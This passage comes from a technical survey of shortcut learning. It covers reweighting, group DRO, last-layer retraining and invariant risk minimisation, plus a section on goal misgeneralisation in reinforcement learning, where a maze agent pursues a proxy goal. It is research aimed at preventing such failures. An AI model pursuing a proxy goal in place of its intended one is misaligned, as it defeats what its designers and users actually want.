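- **Phase Ib** is also short. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start with a disadvantage of roughly a factor of √d. At the end of this phase the network's predictions follow the shortcut on almost all inputs.
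- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network is now confident about the aligned examples, so they have little further influence on the weights. The conflicting examples are too rare to reverse the shortcut's growth, and learning of the XOR almost stops.

As d grows, accuracy at the end of training tends to 100% on aligned examples and to 0% on conflicting ones. The network can represent the correct rule, the XOR, but fails to learn it. In one version of the theorem, this happens even with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn the XOR if there were no shortcut.

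The outcome may be different if the conflicting share stays fixed, say at 5%. The analysis of the first two phases still holds, but the shortcut's growth later reaches a limit. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised version with a single neuron, in which growth stops when the network's confidence in the shortcut matches the share of aligned examples, here 95%. The conflicting examples are then rare but badly wrong, and together they have as much influence as the aligned ones. Both kinds strengthen the XOR weights, which grow exponentially at the rate

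2λ(1 − λ) ln[(1 − λ)/λ].

This is about 0.28 when 5% of examples contradict the shortcut and 0.014 when 0.1% do, so the model learns the core feature about 20 times more slowly at 0.1%. In simulations with 100 input numbers, the shortcut dominated a training run with λ = 0.1. With larger values of λ, some neurons eventually learned the XOR while others kept the shortcut. No proof yet covers a full network with a fixed share of contradicting examples.

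### What depends on the data and what on the learner

These results agree that a shortcut gains influence when conflicting examples become rarer, and that noise in the core feature or the labels can add to the effect. How much influence it gains also depends on the model and its training procedure.

Neural networks tend to prefer simple features. The clearest evidence comes from data without conflicting examples, where nothing in the data favors either feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues with pairs of images, in which a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Networks trained on the pairs relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. The 2026 paper reports a way to find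 networks that use the vehicle, so the preference can be avoided.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this preference as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state the rule, plus the number needed to correct its predictions on N examples:

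total length = L(rule) + N × (average bits per label).

A more complex rule gives a shorter total description only when N is large enough. The background leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per photo, so a perfect animal rule would save about 290 bits over 1,000 photos. If the animal rule took more than 290 additional bits to state, the background rule would give the shorter description. If only 0.1% of photos conflicted with the background rule, the saving would be 0.011 bits per photo, and saving 290 bits would take about 25,000 photos. An animal rule with 92% accuracy leaves 0.40 bits per photo, more than the background's 0.29, so on its own it would never give the shorter description, however many photos there were.

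Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST. The dataset sizes at which it predicted that networks would switch features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which they actually switched. This is good evidence for the trade-off, although the researchers estimated a rule's complexity from how quickly networks learned it. The theory therefore predicts when one feature will replace another, but does not explain why one is easier for a network to learn. More data also did not always help. When the images contained watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks with enough data switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks.

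The training algorithm affects the preference too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more similar speeds, on images of digits with an added pixel as the shortcut. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the more dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can make even a very simple model rely on a shortcut. Suppose a linear model predicts the label from an animal feature that always equals it and a background feature that agrees with it 95% of the time. Minimising the squared error gives the animal a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the squared norm changes the weights to 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the norm. Bombari and Mondelli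 (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version of this result for linear regression. They also show that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. Developers who choose the penalty by testing on such data will therefore tend to get a model that relies on the shortcut to some extent.

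The effect of model size depends on how the model is trained. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had higher worst-group error when training gave more weight to small groups. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training, larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, especially if pre-trained on other data. Size alone therefore doesn't explain well why networks trained the ordinary way use shortcuts.

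Training time matters because models often learn the shortcut first, which some debiasing methods exploit. But this order is not guaranteed. In the linear model, the first step favours the shortcut only if the shortcut's scale times 2p − 1 exceeds the core feature's scale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) likewise finds that early learning in a simplified network depends on both dataset statistics and the strength of each feature.

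All the theorems in this section are about toy models, either linear models or a two-layer network on artificial data. The same mechanisms plausibly explain why deep networks rely on shortcuts in real images, and some experiments support this, but it is unclear how often they cause serious failures outside benchmarks. Qiao and Low tested methods that should resist the combination of label noise and shortcuts, and found no clear advantage over ordinary training on real-world datasets. They suspect that the failure their theory describes is less pronounced in practice.

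## What can be guaranteed when the shortcut is known or exceptions can be sought out?

Debiasing is easiest when someone has recorded the shortcut's value for every training example. In the cow and camel example, developers then know which 950 photos are aligned and which 50 conflict, and they can give the four groups equal importance in training. Debiasing is also easier in simulators, where developers can create new training situations at will and use them to search for exceptions, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Theorems exist for both cases, but they guarantee less than they may seem to.

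### Giving every group the same weight

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. With n examples in four groups, an example from a group of size n_g gets the weight

w_g = n / (4n_g).

Each aligned photo therefore gets a weight of 0.53 and each conflicting photo a weight of 10. For any fixed classifier, the weighted average loss equals the plain average of its four group losses, so it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on a balanced set of photos. The animal classifier does better than the background classifier on such a set, so training that minimises weighted mistakes would choose the animal classifier.

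The estimate is much less precise than one from 1,000 equally weighted photos. If losses vary equally within every group, it is as precise as a plain average over

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

photos. This number is the effective sample size, and the 50 conflicting photos determine almost all of it. With an unlimited supply of aligned photos it would rise only from 190 to 200, whereas 50 more conflicting photos, split evenly between the two small groups, would raise it to about 360.

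Subsampling (or undersampling) balances the groups by discarding data. It keeps 25 photos from each group and trains on those 100 in the ordinary way. Throwing away 900 photos loses less than it seems to, because reweighting all 1,000 gives an effective sample of only 190.

Neither method works if a group is empty. The weight n/(4n_g) then divides by zero, and subsampling would keep zero photos from each group. Leaving out the empty group does not solve the problem. Suppose there are no camels on grass and the other three groups get equal weight. Every photo with grass still shows a cow, so a classifier that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass or a cow fits all the photos. It will call every camel on grass a cow. Adding one photo of a camel on grass would make the weights defined, but the effective sample size would be about 15.

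### Can a better method get more out of the aligned examples?

A cleverer algorithm might extract more from the 950 aligned photos. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a limit on how much any algorithm can gain this way. They consider a large group and a small one, with n_maj and n_min training examples, and a test set that contains both equally. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the probability of each label changes only gradually with the input. Excess error is the amount by which a classifier's test error exceeds the lowest possible error. For every algorithm, there is some distribution for which the expected excess error is at least

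1 / (200 [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3)).

The overlap τ measures how similar the inputs in the two groups are. It is 0 if no input could come from both groups and 1 if the groups have the same distribution. The size of the large group enters the bound only in proportion to τ. If τ is 0, even infinitely many examples from the large group cannot bring the excess error to zero.

Chatterji and colleagues also show that a simple method comes close to this limit. It subsamples the data, divides the range of inputs into about n_min^(1/3) intervals and predicts the more common label in each. Its excess error is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3). When the overlap is small, subsampling is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no algorithm can reduce the worst-case excess error by more than that factor. When the overlap is large, the two bounds no longer match, and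 a method that uses all the data may do much better.

If we treat the aligned photos as the large group and the conflicting photos as the small one, the overlap is close to zero, because a photo that clearly shows a cow on grass cannot also show a cow on sand. The bound is then about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to matter by itself. The rate at which the bound shrinks is more informative, since halving it takes eight times as many conflicting photos.

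The theorem is also pessimistic for photos because it covers cases where the features that identify a cow on grass are unrelated to those that identify a cow on sand. Real cows look much the same in both places, so aligned photos can teach a network something about the conflicting ones. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can beat subsampling only by using additional structure of this kind.

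Their experiment with neural networks fits the theory. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, starting from 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and using weights to correct for the imbalance. Adding dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points, while adding cats raised it little or not at all.

They also collected published results on worst-group accuracy. Subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.6% for the best of the other methods. On CelebA, where it discarded 97% of the training data, it reached 85.6%, compared with 86.9%. It did much worse on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, with 68.9% compared with 78.0%. The examples discarded from MultiNLI evidently contained useful information.

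### Minimising the worst group's loss

Equal weights balance the average loss, but one group can still do badly. Suppose one classifier is right on 99% of three groups and 75% of the fourth, and another is right on 90% of every group. The first has the better average, 93%, so reweighting prefers it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, prefers the second because it minimises the largest of the group losses:

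min over f of max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the average loss of classifier f on group g. Sagawa and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, gave an algorithm for training neural networks this way. It maintains a weight for each group and increases it exponentially with the losses on that group's examples. After rescaling the weights so that they add up to one, it takes an ordinary training step whose size is proportional to the weight of the current example's group.

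This algorithm provably converges if the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. After T steps, the average of the model's parameters over those steps has a worst-group loss that exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, on average over the algorithm's random choices, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound.

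When the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights also gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. The equivalence fails for losses with several local minima, such as those of deep networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives 1.0.

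The convergence theorem covers only the training loss. A network that fits every training photo by memorising the exceptions is optimal for ordinary training, for reweighted training with any set of weights, and for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA.

Group DRO did much better when a much stronger penalty on large weights kept the networks from fitting all the training data. Its worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered ordinary training's worst-group accuracy to 37.8% and 21.3%, because a network that must make some mistakes minimises average loss by making them on the small groups. On MultiNLI, the stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, compared with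 66.0% for ordinary training.

Small groups still tend to have a larger gap between training and test results. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, choosing C by validation. For the cows and camels, this adds 0.2C to the losses of the small groups and about 0.05C to those of the large groups. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

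With all methods tuned similarly, group DRO beat reweighting on both image datasets, by 91.4% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.9% to 83.3% on CelebA. The difference was larger on MultiNLI (77.7% to 64.8%), where reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks trained in the ordinary way learn features of both the object and the background, so the problem may lie mostly in how the last layer combines them. In last-layer retraining, developers train a network on all the data, including the aligned examples, then freeze everything except the last layer and fit a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Only this small dataset needs shortcut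 labels.

The method therefore uses all 1,000 photos to learn what animals and backgrounds look like, and balanced photos only to decide which of these features matter. The minimax theorem does not account for this kind of additional structure. Fitting a linear layer to fixed features with a standard loss is also a convex problem, so training can find the best last layer for the balanced data. The convergence theorem for group DRO would apply to this layer too, but no such result can guarantee that the frozen features include the core feature.

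In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard important attributes before the last layer. So they retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The balanced dataset should also consist of photos the network has not seen. If the network has memorised the 50 conflicting photos, it already labels them correctly, so they provide little information about which features to trust. Developers therefore have to set some aside beforehand, which leaves fewer for the first step.

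### What happens as conflicting examples run out

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests several methods on the two-colour version of Colored MNIST with increasingly strong shortcuts. A classifier that ignores colour can't get much above 75% accuracy. Resampling, which draws examples from small groups more often, has roughly the same effect as reweighting. SCER, the paper's own method, adds a penalty to group DRO that discourages the classifier from using differences between images with the same label but different colours. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

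| Strength of the shortcut | Ordinary training | Resampling | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.9% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 45.4% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| One group empty | 9.7% | 16.3% | 44.1% | 59.6% |

Knowing the groups is almost enough to cancel the shortcut up to a strength of 95%, but all three debiasing methods do much worse at 99%. Resampling's results varied a lot between runs at 99%, so its lead over group DRO there is little evidence that it works better.

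In the last row, the other three groups made up 50%, 10% and 40% of the data. Resampling did only slightly better than ordinary training, as the example without camels on grass would suggest. SCER still worked fairly well, probably because one label appeared with both colours. The method could learn from that label what a change of colour looks like and discourage the model from using colour to predict either label. This works only if colour affects the images of both labels in a similar way.

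In their April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and last-layer retraining under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with 8 training and 2 validation images in each small group. With two such groups, weighting all groups equally gives an effective sample size of about 63.

With correct group labels, group DRO and last-layer retraining usually helped, but not always. On tissue images from two hospitals, where stain colour was the shortcut for detecting cancer, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 23.0%. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, neither method changed worst-group accuracy by more than about 3 percentage points from its starting value of around 40%.

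The study put group DRO and last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To compare all methods on the same models, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to already trained networks and retrained last layers on images from the original training set. Many of the networks already fit these images perfectly, leaving almost no loss to reduce. Last-layer retraining did better on a dataset of ovarian follicles, raising worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. There it had 93 images per group, and the network had labelled only 81.6% of them correctly before retraining.

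### The damage done by wrong group labels

Wrong group labels are especially harmful when conflicting examples are rare. Suppose 5% of the photos have the wrong background recorded. The group for cows on sand then contains about 24 of the 475 cows on grass and 24 of the 25 cows actually on sand, so about half of the group is aligned. When all four recorded groups get equal weight, conflicting photos have only about 25% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the background still predicts the label for the other 75%.

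Delzer and Bender repeated their tests with group labels from a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's predictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the five datasets where the tool produced usable labels. In the two versions of the squares dataset, the network must judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer, true labels | Last layer, inferred labels | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred labels |
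|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| Squares, one small group | 12.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Tissue, one small group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

The inferred labels were almost perfect for the squares, and the results barely changed. On the tissue images, they lowered group DRO's score by 37 points, leaving it below the uncorrected network's. But on the smiling faces, group DRO did much better with the inferred labels, even though only 20% of the images placed in one of the small groups belonged there.

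The likely explanation is the unreliable choice of settings that Delzer and Bender reported. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both right. The study therefore shows that wrong labels can do serious damage, but it can't be used to estimate how much to expect.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds new conflicting examples to the training data, had the highest average group accuracy on six of the study's nine datasets. It alters images until the network changes its answer, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. However, the teacher in these tests was a second network trained on balanced data, so the method had a source of correct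 answers that the other methods lacked.

### Searching for exceptions without knowing the shortcut

In a simulator, developers can generate new situations and calculate the reward in each one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation in this setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. The unintended goal is a proxy that called for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of the training situations.

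The main example is a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere usually distinguish the two goals, just as conflicting photos distinguish the animal from the background.

A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in every situation. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share in later use. Rewards are scaled so that the total in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and a policy that pursues the proxy in a distinguishing maze loses at least C. Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so suppose it finds one whose average reward is within ε of the best.

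The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy in use, where its average reward falls short of the best by more than βC. This is because a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in mazes where the goals agree and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes.

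For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes and training gets within 0.02 of the best average reward. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so it meets this standard. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse faces after training, it will fail in most of them. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. It does not model the learning algorithm or the network, which determine which acceptable policy training finds.

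Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a maze θ is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected reward. An adversary chooses the distribution of mazes that makes the average regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best average reward in use, whatever the values of α and β.

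The agent can see the whole maze, so a single policy can act optimally in every maze and have zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of this optimum has an average regret of at most ε for every distribution of mazes, including the one it meets in use. The mouse that always goes to the corner does not qualify, because the adversary can place the cheese elsewhere in every maze, making the mouse's regret large. When the agent cannot see everything relevant, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

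Regret matters here because some mazes are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, so an adversary that minimised reward could keep choosing such mazes and the mouse would learn nothing. Regret in these mazes is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose them. Group DRO lacks this protection because it uses loss rather than regret, so a group of blurry photos that no classifier can label well could dominate its training.

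The same ε is a much stronger requirement in the second theorem than in the first. A policy can fail in 1% of the mazes and still get within 0.02 of the best average reward, but to get within 0.02 in the worst case it must succeed in practically all of them. It follows almost immediately that a policy meeting the worst-case requirement will do well in use, but finding such a policy is difficult.

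### How well does the search work?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes with two approximations of minimax regret. Prioritised level replay draws mazes at random, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also makes small random changes to the mazes it has kept. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on distinguishing mazes.

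Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of the mazes in the corner environment, and about 1% in an environment where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The threshold was also about 10% in a third environment, where the mouse needed keys to open chests. Most training mazes had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy there, but the test mazes had more keys than chests.

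In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods worked at a 1% share, and some worked at lower shares. They succeeded by finding distinguishing mazes and using them far more often than they would appear by chance. In all three environments, ACCEL worked at every positive share tested when it was given the exact best reward for each maze.

This exact figure is rarely available outside small simulations. The practical version estimates the best reward as the highest one the agent has obtained in that maze. In the environment with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so this estimate and the resulting regret were too low. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The search is therefore most likely to miss exceptions in which the agent has never succeeded.

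### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

The regret theorem covers only situations that the adversary can choose. In the experiments, the replay method could not find distinguishing mazes at α = 0, because it only reuses mazes that it has drawn. ACCEL also failed with its standard changes, which never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. With changes that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even at α = 0. The search therefore needs a way to create exceptions, but not existing examples of them. A fixed archive of photos provides no way to create them, so an adversary could only give more weight to the conflicting photos already there.

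The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing situations. If the designers had rewarded reaching the corner, because the cheese was always there when they wrote the program, a mouse that goes to the corner would have zero measured regret in every maze. The theorem would then guarantee that training produces this behaviour.

Rare mistakes in the reward also have more influence than in ordinary training. Suppose a bug rewards the corner instead of the cheese in one maze out of 100,000. This hardly affects average reward, but a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese in that maze has high measured regret, so the adversary will tend to choose that maze. In theory, the mouse could learn to go to the corner only there, but in practice much of the training would be on that maze, and the mouse might start going to the corner in other mazes too.

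Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations. They also expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because more capable adversaries should be better at finding situations with high regret. But finding these situations would not correct a wrong reward. In a maze, a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. For goals that are harder to specify, designers have had the least opportunity to check the reward in the rare situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

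## How many environments are needed, and how different must they be?

Developers who don't know what the shortcut is may still have environment labels, such as the hospital or country each example came from. Invariant learning methods use these labels to look for features whose relation to the target label is the same in every environment. These methods need neither shortcut labels nor a simulator, but they depend on which environments are available.

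### Looking for a relation that stays the same

The two-colour version of Colored MNIST, in which a quarter of the labels are wrong, has two training environments that differ only in how often the colour agrees with the label. The label "high" is for digits 5 to 9, and red is the colour that agrees with it. The table shows the probability of "high" in each environment, depending on which features a classifier uses.

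| What the classifier sees | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A high digit, colour ignored | 75% | 75% |
| Red, shape ignored | 80% | 90% |
| A high digit in red | 92% | 96% |
| A high digit in green | 43% | 25% |

Only the shape on its own gives the same probability in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues based invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on this property. They look for a representation (a set of features computed from the input) for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. With squared error and similar losses, this requires the average label for each value of the representation to be the same in all environments.

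The loss has to reward accurate probabilities. A classifier that predicts from colour makes the fewest mistakes in both environments, so a loss that only counted mistakes would reveal no difference between them.

Invariance isn't enough by itself, because a representation that throws everything away is also invariant. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

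Here Φ is the representation, w the classifier that uses it and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve because checking the condition is itself an optimisation problem. The practical version fixes w as multiplication by 1 and replaces the condition with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A classifier that uses colour and is tuned to both environments together is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second, so the penalty is positive in both.

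On test images where the colour usually points to the wrong label, the practical version of IRM reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network that saw only grey images. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using results from the test environment, which developers would not have. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error. IRM still had a clear advantage over ordinary training, but choosing the settings by performance in the training environments would have given a network with a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero, favouring neither label.

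### One more environment than there are shortcut features

Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, for linear models, if the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, a predictor that is invariant across roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments is invariant across all of them. With 100 dimensions and a representation that keeps 10, that is 100 environments. They called the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

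Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that this theorem does not connect r to the solution IRM finds. They derive an exact threshold for a specific model, in which the label is +1 or −1 and each feature equals the label times a mean, plus Gaussian noise. The core features have the same means in every environment, while the s shortcut features have means that vary between environments and noise that can vary too. The input is a linear mixture of all these features from which a learner could recover each one, and the learner has unlimited data from E environments.

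If E is greater than s, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM condition with a non-zero classifier uses none of the shortcuts, unless the environments are related in some unlikely way. If E is at most s and the shortcut means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the condition while using the shortcuts. IRM selects it over the best classifier that uses only core features because it has a lower loss.

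An example with two equally noisy shortcut features shows why. Suppose the background has a mean of 2 in one country and 1 in a second, while the lighting has a mean of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both countries, so it looks like a core feature. In a third country where both means are 1, the sum has a mean of 2, which shows that it isn't stable either. No other combination of the two features has the same non-zero mean in all three countries. In general, each environment adds one equation that such a combination has to satisfy, and there are s weights to adjust.

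Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor based entirely on the hidden combination of shortcuts can satisfy the condition and make fewer mistakes than the best core-feature classifier. Under a mild assumption about how balanced the labels are, this happens in any training environment where the combination predicts the label better than all the core features together.

For non-linear representations, a theorem shows that there is a predictor that uses only core features on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on environments far from those in training. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut features grows, so in high dimensions IRM barely penalizes it. This bad solution therefore looks nearly optimal, but the theorem does not show that training would find it.

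### More environments don't fix a faulty test

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure in a simplified Colored MNIST, where each input is two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. The digit bit matches the label 90% of the time, and the colour bit matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives the loss, which is half the squared error.

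| Predictor | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as first defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the same labels because the digit is the stronger feature, and they differ only in confidence. The practical version relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. The results are for an infinitely strong penalty and unlimited data, so neither weak regularisation nor sampling noise explains them.

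This happens because the penalty depends on only one average per environment, so errors can cancel. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best prediction in the 80% environment is 0.946 when the digit and the colour both indicate "high", and 0.385 when only the digit does. The practical version predicts 0.956 and 0.294. The first prediction is overconfident and the second is underconfident, and the errors' contributions to the derivative cancel. The same happens in the 75% environment.

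Adding more environments, however many, would not change this predictor as long as the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them. The failure was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, where IRM did about as badly as ordinary training.

They also prove a more encouraging result about IRM as first defined. It assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the probabilities are analytic functions (a strong kind of smoothness) of the parameters that distinguish the environments. Almost any two environments then suffice to determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result because the two theorems allow different representations. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a wrong grouping would appear invariant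 across two environments only by coincidence. Linear combinations of continuous features form a continuous range, which always includes a wrong combination that appears invariant until the environments outnumber the shortcut features.

### A measure of the difference

With limited data, no two environments match exactly, even on the core feature. Kamath and colleagues imitated this sampling noise by changing the agreement rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. With an infinitely strong penalty, the practical version then found only the predictor that always outputs zero. A learning method must therefore allow for small differences, so the real differences between environments have to be large enough to distinguish from noise.

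Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how large. They divide a d-dimensional input into k core dimensions and d − k shortcut dimensions, and assume that everything is Gaussian and that the core features have the same distribution everywhere. Their separation parameter is

γ = √E[maxⱼ Δⱼ(x)²].

Among examples whose core features have the value x, Δⱼ(x) is the gap between the highest and lowest averages of shortcut feature j across environments. The formula takes the largest gap over all shortcut features at each x, then the root mean square of those gaps over x.

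Their most detailed results concern a simpler model in which the label is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and each shortcut feature is the label times a slope plus noise. Only the slopes vary between environments. With their scaling of the core features, γ is the largest difference in any one slope between environments, so a single shortcut feature with a slope of 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other gives a γ of 0.1.

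If the slopes are the same everywhere, γ is zero and all the environments have the same distribution. Every representation then passes the invariance test, so the test can't identify the core features however much data there is. Outside this model, the test may still work when γ is zero, because γ compares only averages. For example, a shortcut could be noisier in one environment than in another, which would also change how well it predicts the label.

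### Every shortcut direction has to vary

A large γ isn't sufficient either, because it may come from a single feature. If we treat the means for background and lighting as slopes, the first two countries have a γ of 1 although the sum of the two features never changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use the matrix

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments,

where μₑ lists the slopes in environment e. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the slopes vary in the direction where they vary least. With two countries it is 0, and the third country raises it to 1 while γ stays the same.

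If the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, the core features are identifiable except in rare cases where differences cancel exactly. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Here it is a sufficient condition, but fewer environments can be enough if the shortcuts vary in a more restricted way.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove that the same requirement holds for groups that an algorithm has inferred from the data. If some function of the shortcuts predicts the label equally well in every group, the best solution for invariant learning will use that function. *SplitJEPA* (2026) applies a similar condition to learning representations from pairs of observations. Together, the pairs must reveal every changeable direction, though no single pair has to reveal them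 all.

Exact cancellation is rare but can occur when environments are very different. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a shortcut has a slope of 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best linear prediction of the label from this shortcut is 0.4 times its value in both environments, so the shortcut passes IRM's test. The prediction's squared error averages 0.5 over the two environments, the same as the core feature's. Zhou and colleagues' criterion would detect the shortcut because it compares the whole distribution of the label, and the prediction errors have a variance of 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

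### Small differences need a lot of data

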